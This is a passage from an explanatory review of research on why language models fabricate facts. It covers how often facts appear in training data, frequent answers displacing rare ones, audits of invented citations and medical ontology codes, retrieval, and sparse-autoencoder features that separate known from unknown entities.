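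Kandpal and colleagues tested retrieval by giving GPT-Neo models three paragraphs from a keyword search of Wikipedia. Accuracy improved at every level of rarity, and most for rare facts. The search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph when the fact was rare.

The researchers argued that five times as much training data would usually bring only small gains, and that more varied data might not help either, because the same facts are rare everywhere. When they ranked the TriviaQA questions by document count in five different text collections, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Accuracy rose with model size, but slowly. Extending the trend for BLOOM on rare facts, the team estimated that a model would need over a quintillion parameters to match people who can look at the source (the paper's introduction says a quadrillion). This estimate is better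 read as a description of how slowly accuracy rose within one family of models than as a forecast, since later developers also changed the data and the training.

Small models released since then still do badly on PopQA. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested four base models and used beam search to list each model's 50 most likely answers.

| Base model | First answer correct | Correct answer among the top 50 |
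|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 42% |
| Llama3-8B | 24% | 49% |

More than tripling the size of Qwen3 added six points. Liu and colleagues report that several larger proprietary models with better reasoning also did poorly on PopQA.

They take the gap between the two columns as a sign that the models have stored many facts that they fail to produce. Asked what Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th. This is weak evidence of memory because provinces often share a name with their capital, so the answer could be a guess. With 50 attempts, a model will also sometimes name the right composer or country by chance.

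### Deciding how often each fact appears

Researchers who write the training text can vary how often facts appear while keeping nearly everything else the same. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and the year. Almost none of the statements the models generated were false when no training statement appeared just once, but about half were false when every training statement did. The theorem allows the rate of false statements to be lower than the singleton rate if a model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration rose with the singleton rate.

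They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, by training the finished models further on a smaller set of text, in this case invented biographies. The share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again made fewer false statements when that share was lower. These errors are fabrications, or at least false combinations of real parts, such as a film with another film's director. The researchers set the frequencies themselves, so the effect is causal.

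The experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing each fact again from the benefit of having fewer facts to learn. Each training set had the same total number of biographies, so a set with few singletons also contained fewer different people. This gave the model less to memorize and fewer details to mix up.

Miao and Kearns also repeated some of the data while keeping the singleton rate fixed. On a training set in which about 28% of biographies appeared once, they randomly chose 5% of the examples and showed each of them ten times during the last third of training. The smallest T5 model then produced about 40% fewer false statements. Its accuracy when asked for a particular person's details stayed roughly where it was before the repetition began, whereas with ordinary training it would have kept improving slowly.

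This result may not apply to chatbots, because nearly all of them are decoder-only models like GPT-2, which read and write in a single stream, while T5 has a separate part for reading. In both GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucination. Early repetition reduced it, but only by 8% to 10%, and doing both had no benefit.

The remedy also works mainly on text that a model generates without being asked a specific question. Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it writes about those more often and less often about facts it has barely learned. This shift doesn't help a user who asks for the goalkeeper's birthday, because the user has already chosen the subject. Miao and Kearns also warn that models could become prone to bringing up the repeated facts.

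Training data with fewer singletons may also have a drawback. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, varied the singleton rate in training sets for two scientific tasks: proposing chemical formulas with given properties, and proposing changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. More singletons led to more correct answers that the models could not have seen. A model that has learned from many one-off examples puts more probability on things it hasn't seen, and in chemistry some of those are true. With birthdays, such answers are right only by chance.

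### When recall and fabrication begin

Zucchet and colleagues also studied what their small models were learning during the long plateau before they began to attach dates to people. At various stages of training, the team saved one model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. They then trained a new model from scratch with these patterns in place of its own. The new model learned faster with patterns from late in the plateau than with patterns from early on, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau. During the plateau, a model apparently learns to attend to the name when it predicts the date.

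The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. A model can learn how to recall facts from a few frequent people and then use that skill for everyone. But after the plateau, it learns about the rare people more slowly because they contribute fewer examples. Zucchet and colleagues found that an uneven mixture left the model with the most knowledge when there were many people or little training time. Starting with a subset of people and adding the rest later worked even better.

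These models' confident answers about people they had never seen are the clearest examples of fabrication, because the models had nothing to recall or work out. The models began giving such answers at the same time as they gained real knowledge. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model that has learned to give a date for every name will also give one for unknown names.

### Adding new facts afterwards

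Developers could try to add missing facts to a model by fine-tuning it. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, knowledge of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. The more new people there were, the worse the collapse. Mixing in biographies of the original people repaired some of the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause a collapse, so the new facts must have caused it, rather than fine-tuning itself.

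The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse. The model still attended to the right positions, but the knowledge it had stored was damaged. The team reproduced the main behaviour in a tiny network with no attention, which suggests that the damage happens in the MLPs, where new associations overwrite old ones.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a language model and varied the share of training questions whose answers it didn't already know. The model learned those answers slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to get other questions wrong, including ones it could answer before. This is causal evidence because the researchers controlled the share of new facts. The errors are wrong answers to test questions, and some may be mix-ups or forgotten facts instead of inventions.

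### How frequent answers displace rare ones

A rare fact also has to compete with common facts of the same kind. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two brands of shoes. Suppose that the training text states 1,000 times that Brand A's shoes are red and only once that Brand B's are blue. Roughly speaking, they argue, training tries to maximize

1,000 × P(red | Brand A) + 1 × P(blue | Brand B)

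where P is the probability that the model gives to each colour after reading the brand. A model that knows both facts scores 1,001. One that ignores the brand and always says "red" scores 1,000, so it has almost nothing to gain from learning about Brand B.

Real training uses logarithms of probabilities, which this formula leaves out, but the conclusion survives. The best a model can do without reading the brand is to give "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 and "blue" a probability of 1/1,001. Its average loss is then

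[1,000 × ln(1,001/1,000) + 1 × ln(1,001)] / 1,001 ≈ 0.008

per sentence, compared with zero for a model that knows both facts. If the two sentences were equally common, ignoring the brand would cost ln 2, or 0.69, nearly ninety times as much. So the pressure to tell the brands apart is very weak. Until the model learns to do so, it will say that Brand B's shoes are red 99.9% of the time.

The software that picks tokens can make this worse. Badhe and colleagues point out that common settings discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, and that the right answer to a rare question is often among those discarded. With such a setting, the model in the example would never output "blue".

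A model that has learned "red" will repeat it with confidence, whereas a model with no idea of the goalkeeper's birthday may give a different date each time. Asking twice and comparing the answers, the remedy from the SimpleQA experiment, should therefore catch the invented birthday more easily than the wrong colour. Displacement also needs a dominant answer. Shoe colours and occupations have one, but no date is common enough to displace the other 364, and each DOI belongs to a single article. Displacement therefore probably explains few of the invented identifiers.

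Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by collecting the wrong answers that a model favoured for each type of question, then training it to make those answers less likely and the true ones more likely. This raised the PopQA accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 13% to 38%. Training only on the true answers reached 30%, so suppressing the favoured wrong answers added eight points. Both methods appear to have trained on the test questions, so the gains measure memorization. The results show that making a favoured wrong answer less likely helps the model give the right one. They do not show that the model favoured the wrong answer because of its frequency, since the study did not count frequencies in any training data.

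A controlled study supports that link, at least for a simpler task. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and asked them which of two countries is larger. Brazil is far larger than France, but their source text mentions France about three times as often. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country they had seen more. Later they favoured either the first or the last country in the question. They learned to answer correctly only if the training text contained enough such comparisons.

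When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker, which shows that frequency caused it. Some of the preference remained late in training, when the models were still more accurate if the right answer was the more frequent country. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every model went through all of them on every task. Because the question named both countries, the errors are wrong choices, not fabrications. Choosing the more frequent country is a reasonable strategy, because larger countries tend to get more mentions.

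The evidence for recent large models is mixed. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked models which scientist was meant. One example describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the candidates. A model that responds to the words "special relativity" but overlooks the "not" will choose Einstein.

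Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, allowed only brief reasoning, chose the wrong scientist in 24% of cases, and in 61% of those it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, error rates fell to 3.4% or less. So models sometimes give a wrong answer because they fail to use a fact they have.

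When a model picks the wrong one of two named people, Hu and colleagues attribute the error to associations that were more frequent in the training data, and they prove a theorem to that effect. But the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the odds between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result. They also could not measure training frequencies, so they used fame on Wikipedia as a substitute, and the result was the opposite of what their explanation predicts. Claude was wrong 17% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two and 34% of the time when not. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors must come from a link between a person and a particular attribute, not from a preference for famous names. That is possible, but nobody has yet counted those links. The study explicitly excludes open-ended fabrication.

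### Whether training-data counts can flag a wrong answer

If rare facts lead to errors, a developer might check how often a question's words appear in the training data and distrust the answer when they are rare. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* with RedPajama, a family of open models with 1.3 trillion tokens of published training text. They built a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it, which lets a program count any phrase quickly. They used it to count how often the n-grams (runs of one to five tokens) in each question, and the shorter n-grams in each answer, appear in the training text.

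The counts by themselves predicted correctness poorly. On two tests of general knowledge, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the frequency of a question's phrases separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On CoQA, where the model is given a passage containing the answer, the frequency of the question's phrases was not useful, but the frequency of the answer itself was.

One problem is that exact wording is a crude measure of whether a fact is in the data. In the NQ-Open questions, 21% of four-token runs and 44% of five-token runs appear nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens. Many of these are ordinary phrases, and the model may well have read the same fact in other words. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts avoid this problem, but a detector can't use them in the same way because they require knowing the correct answer in advance.

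Adding the counts to the probability that the model assigned to its own answer helped a little in telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers trained a small decision tree to do this, using equal numbers of each. The counts raised its accuracy from 77% to 78% on TriviaQA and from 71% to 73% on CoQA. On NQ-Open, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, but a simple cutoff on the probability alone reached 64%, and the results varied a lot from run to run. Some of the improvement came from catching replies that consisted only of "Q:", which are failures to answer rather than false specifics.

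Zhang and colleagues state that their results are correlational, and they label any answer that doesn't match the answer key a hallucination, so the study can't show how well counts would identify fabrications. Used alone, the probability the model assigned to its answer predicted these mismatches more reliably than any of the counts.

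## Field studies of fabricated citations and codes

Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a given fact appeared in the training data of open models, but outsiders can't do this for most deployed models. Anyone can look up a reference or an identifier, though, and researchers have checked model output against library catalogues, clinical vocabularies and lists of security weaknesses such as CWE. To estimate how often an item appeared in training, they use stand-ins such as citation counts or the number of published articles that contain a code. Their results depend heavily on which stand-in they choose.

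### Invented references in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. It estimates that papers in these four collections cited 146,932 non-existent works in 2025.

The researchers first searched for each title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

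A title that still has no match may belong to a real work, because authors also misspell titles and cite obscure reports. The unmatched rate was stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the team treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

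Subtracting a baseline matters because a detector's errors can easily outnumber the references that were really invented. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references it covered in surveys of AI research were phantoms. Its authors then checked the source files of 50 surveys, found a rate of about 0.14%, and traced the original figure to mistakes in extracting and classifying citations. But subtracting a baseline gives only a total, so Zhao and colleagues can't tell which of the unmatched references a model invented.

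The figure for 2025 is also an extrapolation, since the data stop in August and the team assumed that the trends continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the estimated 12,738 fabricated citations in August come from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample. Factors other than AI, such as delays in indexing the newest papers, could also have raised the rate of unmatched citations. But the rate was higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same held for individual papers.

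The true number is probably higher, because the audit checks only titles. A real title with an invented journal, page range or DOI passes. An invented title also passes if several papers have already cited it, because the team accepted such citations as evidence that a work exists.

These percentages are not model error rates, because people wrote most of the references, and authors, moderators and editors had a chance to remove the false ones. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 cited by Zhao and colleagues, models invented between 20% and 91% of the citations they produced. The invented references that remain in papers tend to appear alongside real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85% of the invented references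 got past checking and into the journal version. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found 20 papers with invented citations at leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025, or 2.6% of that year's papers.

The audit did not measure how rare each reference was, but the names of the supposed authors give some indication. Names in fabricated references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher. When a name did match, the researcher had published 69% more papers and received 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references. A model that fills the author field with names common in text on the topic would produce this pattern. The matching method could account for part of the gap, since a made-up "J. Smith" is more likely to be matched to a J. Smith who has published a lot. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent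 authors, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that models suggested many of those references too.

Every invention in this estimate is a title. Kalai and Vempala argued that pretraining gives a model no statistical reason to invent titles, so if they are right, the singleton rate does not explain these references. The request may be part of the cause, because a user who asks for ten references on a narrow topic may be asking for more than the model can recall.

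### Citation counts and accurate recall

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) used citation counts to test whether models describe well-known papers more accurately. GPT-4.1 suggested five papers on each of 20 computer science topics without a search engine, and Niimi looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. According to an extended analysis, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026), 15 records were entirely correct, 68 described real papers with some details wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist.

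Niimi then turned each generated reference and its true counterpart into vectors and measured how similar they were, with 1 meaning identical. Over 81 of the real papers (the scores imply 83), similarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. The fitted line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

so each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2.

Niimi's conclusion that GPT-4.1 recalls references almost word for word once they have more than about 1,000 citations describes the best cases better than the typical one. The fitted line gives a similarity of only 0.74 at 1,000 citations, and a record with false co-authors, journal and page numbers scored 0.80. Niimi's exact threshold, 1,248, is the lowest citation count among the nearly perfect records, and errors continue well above it. For example, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong journal, volume and pages for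 the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which has over 12,000 citations.

The correlation also leaves out the 17 invented papers, because a paper that does not exist has no citation count. It therefore shows how well the model recalls the details of real papers but can't show when the model invents one. In another test, Niimi scored records from 0 (invented) to 2 (entirely correct), and the average was 1.25 for records above the median of 818 citations and 0.73 for those below it. This test covers all 100 records, so Niimi must have counted the invented papers as having few citations or none. If all 17 were in the lower group, which fits the reported averages exactly, most of the difference results from putting them there. Without the invented papers, the averages would be 1.24 and 1.09.

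Among the 68 partly correct records, the correlation between a detail's accuracy and the paper's citation count was 0.60 for titles, 0.57 for co-authors, 0.50 for first authors, 0.37 for journals, 0.31 for page numbers and 0.25 for volumes. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. This ordering makes sense if accuracy depends on how often a detail appears in text, because people often mention a paper by its title and first author, while volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists.

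The year of publication had almost no correlation with citations (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when a topic was most active, but the prompt is a simpler explanation, since it specified "recent" papers and showed 2023 as the example year. All four errors that Niimi details have the year 2023, though the true years range from 2020 to 2022. A wrong year can also lead to further errors. For one of these papers, the model named a conference series and gave volume 36, which is the right volume for 2023, but the paper appeared in a journal in 2022.

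Niimi writes that the required output format effectively prevented the model from saying "I don't know", but the prompt ended with an instruction to leave a field empty if unsure. The model could have left out a doubtful volume or page number, yet it often gave a false one. It may sometimes have used the option, since one of the invented records has no volume or page numbers. It had no equally clear way to leave out a whole paper, because the prompt asked for five.

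Some errors came from mixing up well-known works. GPT-4.1 credited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote two famous papers with similar titles but not this one. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* also describes the fabrications in AI surveys as recombinations of real elements. A model can make this kind of error even with a reference that appears often, if similar references also appear often.

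A hundred records from one model in one field are a small sample for setting thresholds. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) ran a similar task on two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Niimi reports that both still invented references. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, and found that more of the references could be verified when the model reasoned for longer.

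### Codes in biomedical vocabularies

In a test on codes, researchers choose the items, so every question has a correct answer whose frequency they can estimate. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) reports a test of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on two vocabularies. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) lists signs and symptoms of disease, such as ataxia, which has the code HP:0001251. The Gene Ontology (GO) describes what genes and proteins do, and the study used its terms for parts of the cell. The researchers asked each model for the codes of 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 GO terms, and told it to return only the code. Both models were right on about 9% of HPO terms and 17% to 18% of GO terms.

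Hier and colleagues compared these results with nine properties of the terms and codes. Exposure to the code itself predicted success best. They measured exposure by counting the PubMed Central articles that contain the code and the times curators had used the term to label a disease or protein in public databases that list the codes. The length of a term and its place in the hierarchy mattered little.

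Curators had never used 40% of the HPO terms and 54% of the GO terms. The models gave the right code for only 0.3% of these unused HPO terms and 0.4% of the unused GO terms. That implies an accuracy of about 15% for the HPO terms curators had used and 36% to 39% for the GO terms they had used.

Another predictor was whether the seven digits of a code begin with 000. HPO codes with this prefix were easier for the models, but there was almost no such effect in GO. Hier and colleagues suggest that the HPO codes were easier because tokenizers split them in a regular way. They may also have been easier because only four digits are left to memorize. And if HPO numbered its terms roughly in order, low numbers belong to older terms, which have had more time to appear in print.

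An earlier study by members of the same group, *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2024), separates a model's exposure to the identifier from its exposure to the name. The researchers asked GPT-4 for four kinds of identifier and counted how often both the name and the identifier appear in PubMed Central.

| Identifier | GPT-4 accuracy | Average count of the identifier | Average count of the name | Correlation of accuracy with identifier count | Correlation of accuracy with name count |
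|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO code | 8% | 1 | 22,255 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| GO code | 33% | 17 | 72,887 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Protein accession number | 46% | 29 | 19,016 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Gene symbol | 95% | 11,366 | 19,026 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(The accuracies follow from the study's counts of correct answers. Its own table lists 67% for GO codes, which is the share that GPT-4 got wrong.)

The name of a symptom appears in about 22,000 articles on average, and its HPO code in about one. Whether GPT-4 gives the correct code is almost unrelated to how common the name is. The count of the code has a correlation of 0.33 with correct answers, and it alone ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 for HPO and 0.90 for GO. Zhang and colleagues reached only about 0.6 by counting phrases from general-knowledge questions. Counting probably works better for codes because each code is a single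 fixed string, while a phrase count misses facts that the text states in other words.

Gene symbols are an exception because they are not arbitrary. TP53 stands for "tumor protein p53", so a model can work out much of the symbol from the name. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, confirmed this difference by fine-tuning a small Llama model on 200 pairs of names and identifiers from each vocabulary. The model learned to give some gene symbols that were not in the fine-tuning data, but it gained almost nothing on unseen HPO and GO terms.

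In the same experiment, the model learned 77% of the GO codes in its training data but only 2.5% of the HPO codes, although the training included each term-code pair 100 times, in five wordings over 20 passes. Pericharla and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining, where GO codes had probably appeared more often, so the model had already partly learned them. That is plausible, but the two vocabularies differ in other ways, and the study did not control for earlier exposure.

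### Wrong codes that exist

A wrong code may not exist, or it may be the real code of another concept. Checking a list of valid codes catches only the first kind of error. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) counted both kinds in four older models. Only 8% of GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology (GO) codes were non-existent, compared with 30% of its wrong codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The rest belonged to other concepts. A random seven-digit number would be a GO code only about 0.4% of the time, so GPT-4 was not producing digits at random.

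Frequent codes seem to displace rare ones, as "red" displaced "blue" in the shoe example. Pythia, the weakest model, answered 42,854 questions about GO with only 1,353 different codes. The codes that Pythia, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 gave most often tended to be ones that appear on many web pages, but GPT-4 showed no such pattern. Displacement may explain many of the cases where a model gives a real but incorrect code, but it can't explain codes that don't exist.

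Bombieri and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the number of web pages that contain both a code and its label. The correlation for GPT-4 on GO was 0.98, compared with 0.31 in the study by Do and colleagues. It was higher mainly because Bombieri and colleagues sorted the terms into 50 groups by frequency and used each group's average accuracy, which removes most of the variation between individual terms.

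### SNOMED CT codes from newer models

A study of more recent models seems to contradict these findings. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. They counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the March 2025 US release.

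The team tried four set-ups. In the first, the prompt supplied the phrases to code. In the second, the model had to find the phrases itself, and in the third it also had to give their exact character positions. In the fourth, a search supplied candidate codes for the phrases the model had found. The table shows the share of codes that did not exist. The first figure in each cell counts every occurrence of a code, and the second counts each different code once.

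| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 14% / 38% | 14% / 34% | 19% / 53% |
| Model finds phrases | 14% / 28% | 11% / 25% | 18% / 35% |
| Model finds phrases and positions | 12% / 19% | 14% / 42% | 19% / 55% |
| Search supplies candidates | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

Invented codes make up a larger share of a model's distinct codes than of all the codes it writes, because models repeat real codes more often than invented ones. If a model writes one real code eight times and two invented codes once each, invented codes make up 20% of its output but two-thirds of its distinct codes. The share of total output is the right figure for estimating how many entries in a patient's record need correcting.

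Even so, real but wrong codes were a bigger problem than non-existent ones. When the prompt supplied the phrases, Claude Opus gave the right code 45% of the time, a non-existent code 14% of the time and a real but wrong code 41% of the time. The 41% may be too high, because much of the answer key came from software made by Emtelligent, a company that sells a rival coding system. Born and most of the other researchers work there, and they acknowledge that this favours their own product. The answer key doesn't affect the count of non-existent codes, which depends only on the SNOMED release.

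The prompt for finding phrases and positions told the model to write a row of zeros if it was uncertain of a code. The prompts for the other two set-ups without a search did not offer this option. GPT-5.2 had its lowest rate of non-existent codes with this prompt, but both Claude models had their highest rate when each different code was counted once. Allowing the model to abstain therefore had no consistent effect, though the set-ups also differed in difficulty.

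Most of the invented codes would be easy to catch. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, which a formula determines from the other digits. In the set-ups without a search, between 96% and 99% of the distinct non-existent codes broke the vocabulary's formatting rules, usually because the check digit was wrong. The study's conclusion puts this share at about a third, which does not match its own tables. The models had learned what a code looks like but did not apply the formula. A short program could therefore reject nearly all of these codes without a copy of SNOMED, though it would miss real codes that were wrong.

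### Counting concepts and counting codes

Born and colleagues found that language models invented codes for rare concepts only very slightly more often than for common ones. They used Emtelligent's software to count how often each concept came up in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between this count and the share of non-existent codes was −0.039.

But doctors write "MCV" (mean corpuscular volume, a measure of red blood cells) and not its SNOMED code, so a common concept can have a rare code. Do and colleagues measured the frequency of both names and codes for the same terms, and their study suggests that this difference explains the result. Accuracy on HPO codes had a correlation of 0.33 with the frequency of the code, but only 0.03 with the frequency of the name. The latter is about as weak as the correlation that Born and colleagues found, though the signs differ because Born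 and colleagues measured invention instead of accuracy. The conflict therefore probably disappears if one counts codes in text instead of concepts in clinical notes, but this is an inference, since neither study counted SNOMED codes in anything like training text.

The errors support this explanation. The models most often gave non-existent codes for abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV, MCH and RDW, which are very common in clinical notes. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests, and gave the correct LOINC code for MCV. It may have seen the LOINC code next to the abbreviation more often than the SNOMED code. The models also invented codes slightly more often for more specific concepts, and Born and colleagues suggest that codes for general concepts are more common in training data.

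Another possible explanation is that the studies measured different errors. Hier and colleagues and Do and colleagues counted every wrong code, while Born and colleagues counted only non-existent ones. A model with no memory of a code may give a frequent code instead, which exists, while a model with a partial memory may get one digit wrong and produce a code that doesn't exist. Bombieri and colleagues found some support for this idea. For most models, wrong codes were closer to the right one when the code-label pair was more common. If this explanation is correct, invention would be most common at middling frequencies, and a simple correlation between frequency and invention could be near zero even with the right counts. Born and colleagues could test both explanations by counting SNOMED codes in PubMed Central and comparing the counts with the outputs they already have.

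### What retrieval changes

A model doesn't have to remember a code if a program can search for it. In Born and colleagues' study, the model listed the medical phrases in a summary, and a program found the five SNOMED concepts whose names were most similar to each phrase. The model then chose one of the five or wrote a row of zeros if none fitted. GPT-5.2 produced no non-existent codes, and each Claude model produced one.

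The models still found only 23% to 25% of the entries in the answer key (recall), and only 16% to 20% of the entries they produced were correct (precision). A model can't choose the right code if the search doesn't return it, and Born and colleagues tried only one search method with five candidates.

The paper concludes that retrieval prevents invention but lowers recall, because the models scored 32% to 55% when they found the phrases and recalled the codes from memory. The scores with and without retrieval may not be comparable. Without a search, Claude Opus had a precision of 68%, yet it chose the right code only 45% of the time when the prompt supplied the phrases. The 68% therefore probably measures whether the model found the right phrases, regardless of the codes it gave them. Retrieval helped all three models on a score that does take the codes into account, which is the overlap between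 the text the model labelled with each concept and the text labelled in the answer key. Claude Opus rose from 9% to 15%, and GPT-5.2 from 5% to 12%. KIRI, a dictionary lookup program that cannot invent a code, scored 50%.

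## Intervention experiments on known-entity and unknown-entity features

Field studies record what a model writes, so they can't show whether a model that gives a false code has any internal sign that it lacks the true one. Researchers can look for such a sign in the model's hidden states. To test for cause and effect, they can also change those states while the model runs and see whether it starts or stops abstaining. Ferrando and colleagues did both, and most later experiments build on theirs.

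### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A hidden state in Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model that most of these experiments use, is a list of 2,304 numbers. Few of the numbers mean anything on their own, because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to split hidden states into more meaningful parts. It approximates a hidden state x as a sum:

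x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of 2,304 numbers, the direction of one feature. Each a is that feature's activation, meaning how much of the direction the hidden state contains, and b is a constant. To find the activations, the autoencoder multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and sets every result below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimizes

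‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first part penalizes inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The result can be very sparse. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used an autoencoder with 32,768 features, only 50 of which are active at a time, for a small Qwen model.

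Researchers infer what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it, so a label such as "unknown entity" is an interpretation and can be too broad or wrong.

Steering means adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the hidden state:

x(new) = x + αd

The later layers then run as usual. If the model's behaviour changes more than it does with random directions of the same length, the direction influences that behaviour. But a large α can produce a hidden state unlike any that real text produces, and the model's response may then be weak evidence of how it normally works. Researchers can also remove a direction by altering the weights so that no part of the model can add anything along it.

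### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues collected 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore describe what the model can recall, which may differ from what its training data contained.

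The attributes for players were birthplace, birth date and teams, so the rule counts a player as known if the model gets the birthplace and a team right but invents the birth date. The researchers acknowledge that a model can also guess a song's genre without knowing the song.

They then ran an autoencoder on the hidden state at the last token of each name and scored every feature by how well it separated the two groups. For a feature that responds to unknown entities, the score is

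separation = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

Suppose a feature activates on 90% of unknown players and 10% of known players, for a score of 0.80, and on 60% of unknown songs and 25% of known songs, for a score of 0.35. If its scores for films and cities lie in between, its overall score is 0.35, the lowest of the four. A feature that scores 0.50 on every type would rank higher. Using the lowest score therefore favours features that respond to unfamiliar names of any kind. The researchers also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

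Scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 of 26, and levelled off. The best known-entity feature responded to names such as Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

On ordinary web pages, the correlation between either feature's activation and the probability of the token was below 0.07 in all three models the team tested. This suggests that the features are not just responding to surprising text, which was a concern because the tokens of a rare name are hard to predict.

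A second check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The unknown-entity feature was active more often, as expected, but a Gemma model that relied on it alone would fail to flag nearly half of the songs as unknown. Some titles may have appeared in the training data, for instance because an older song has the same name.

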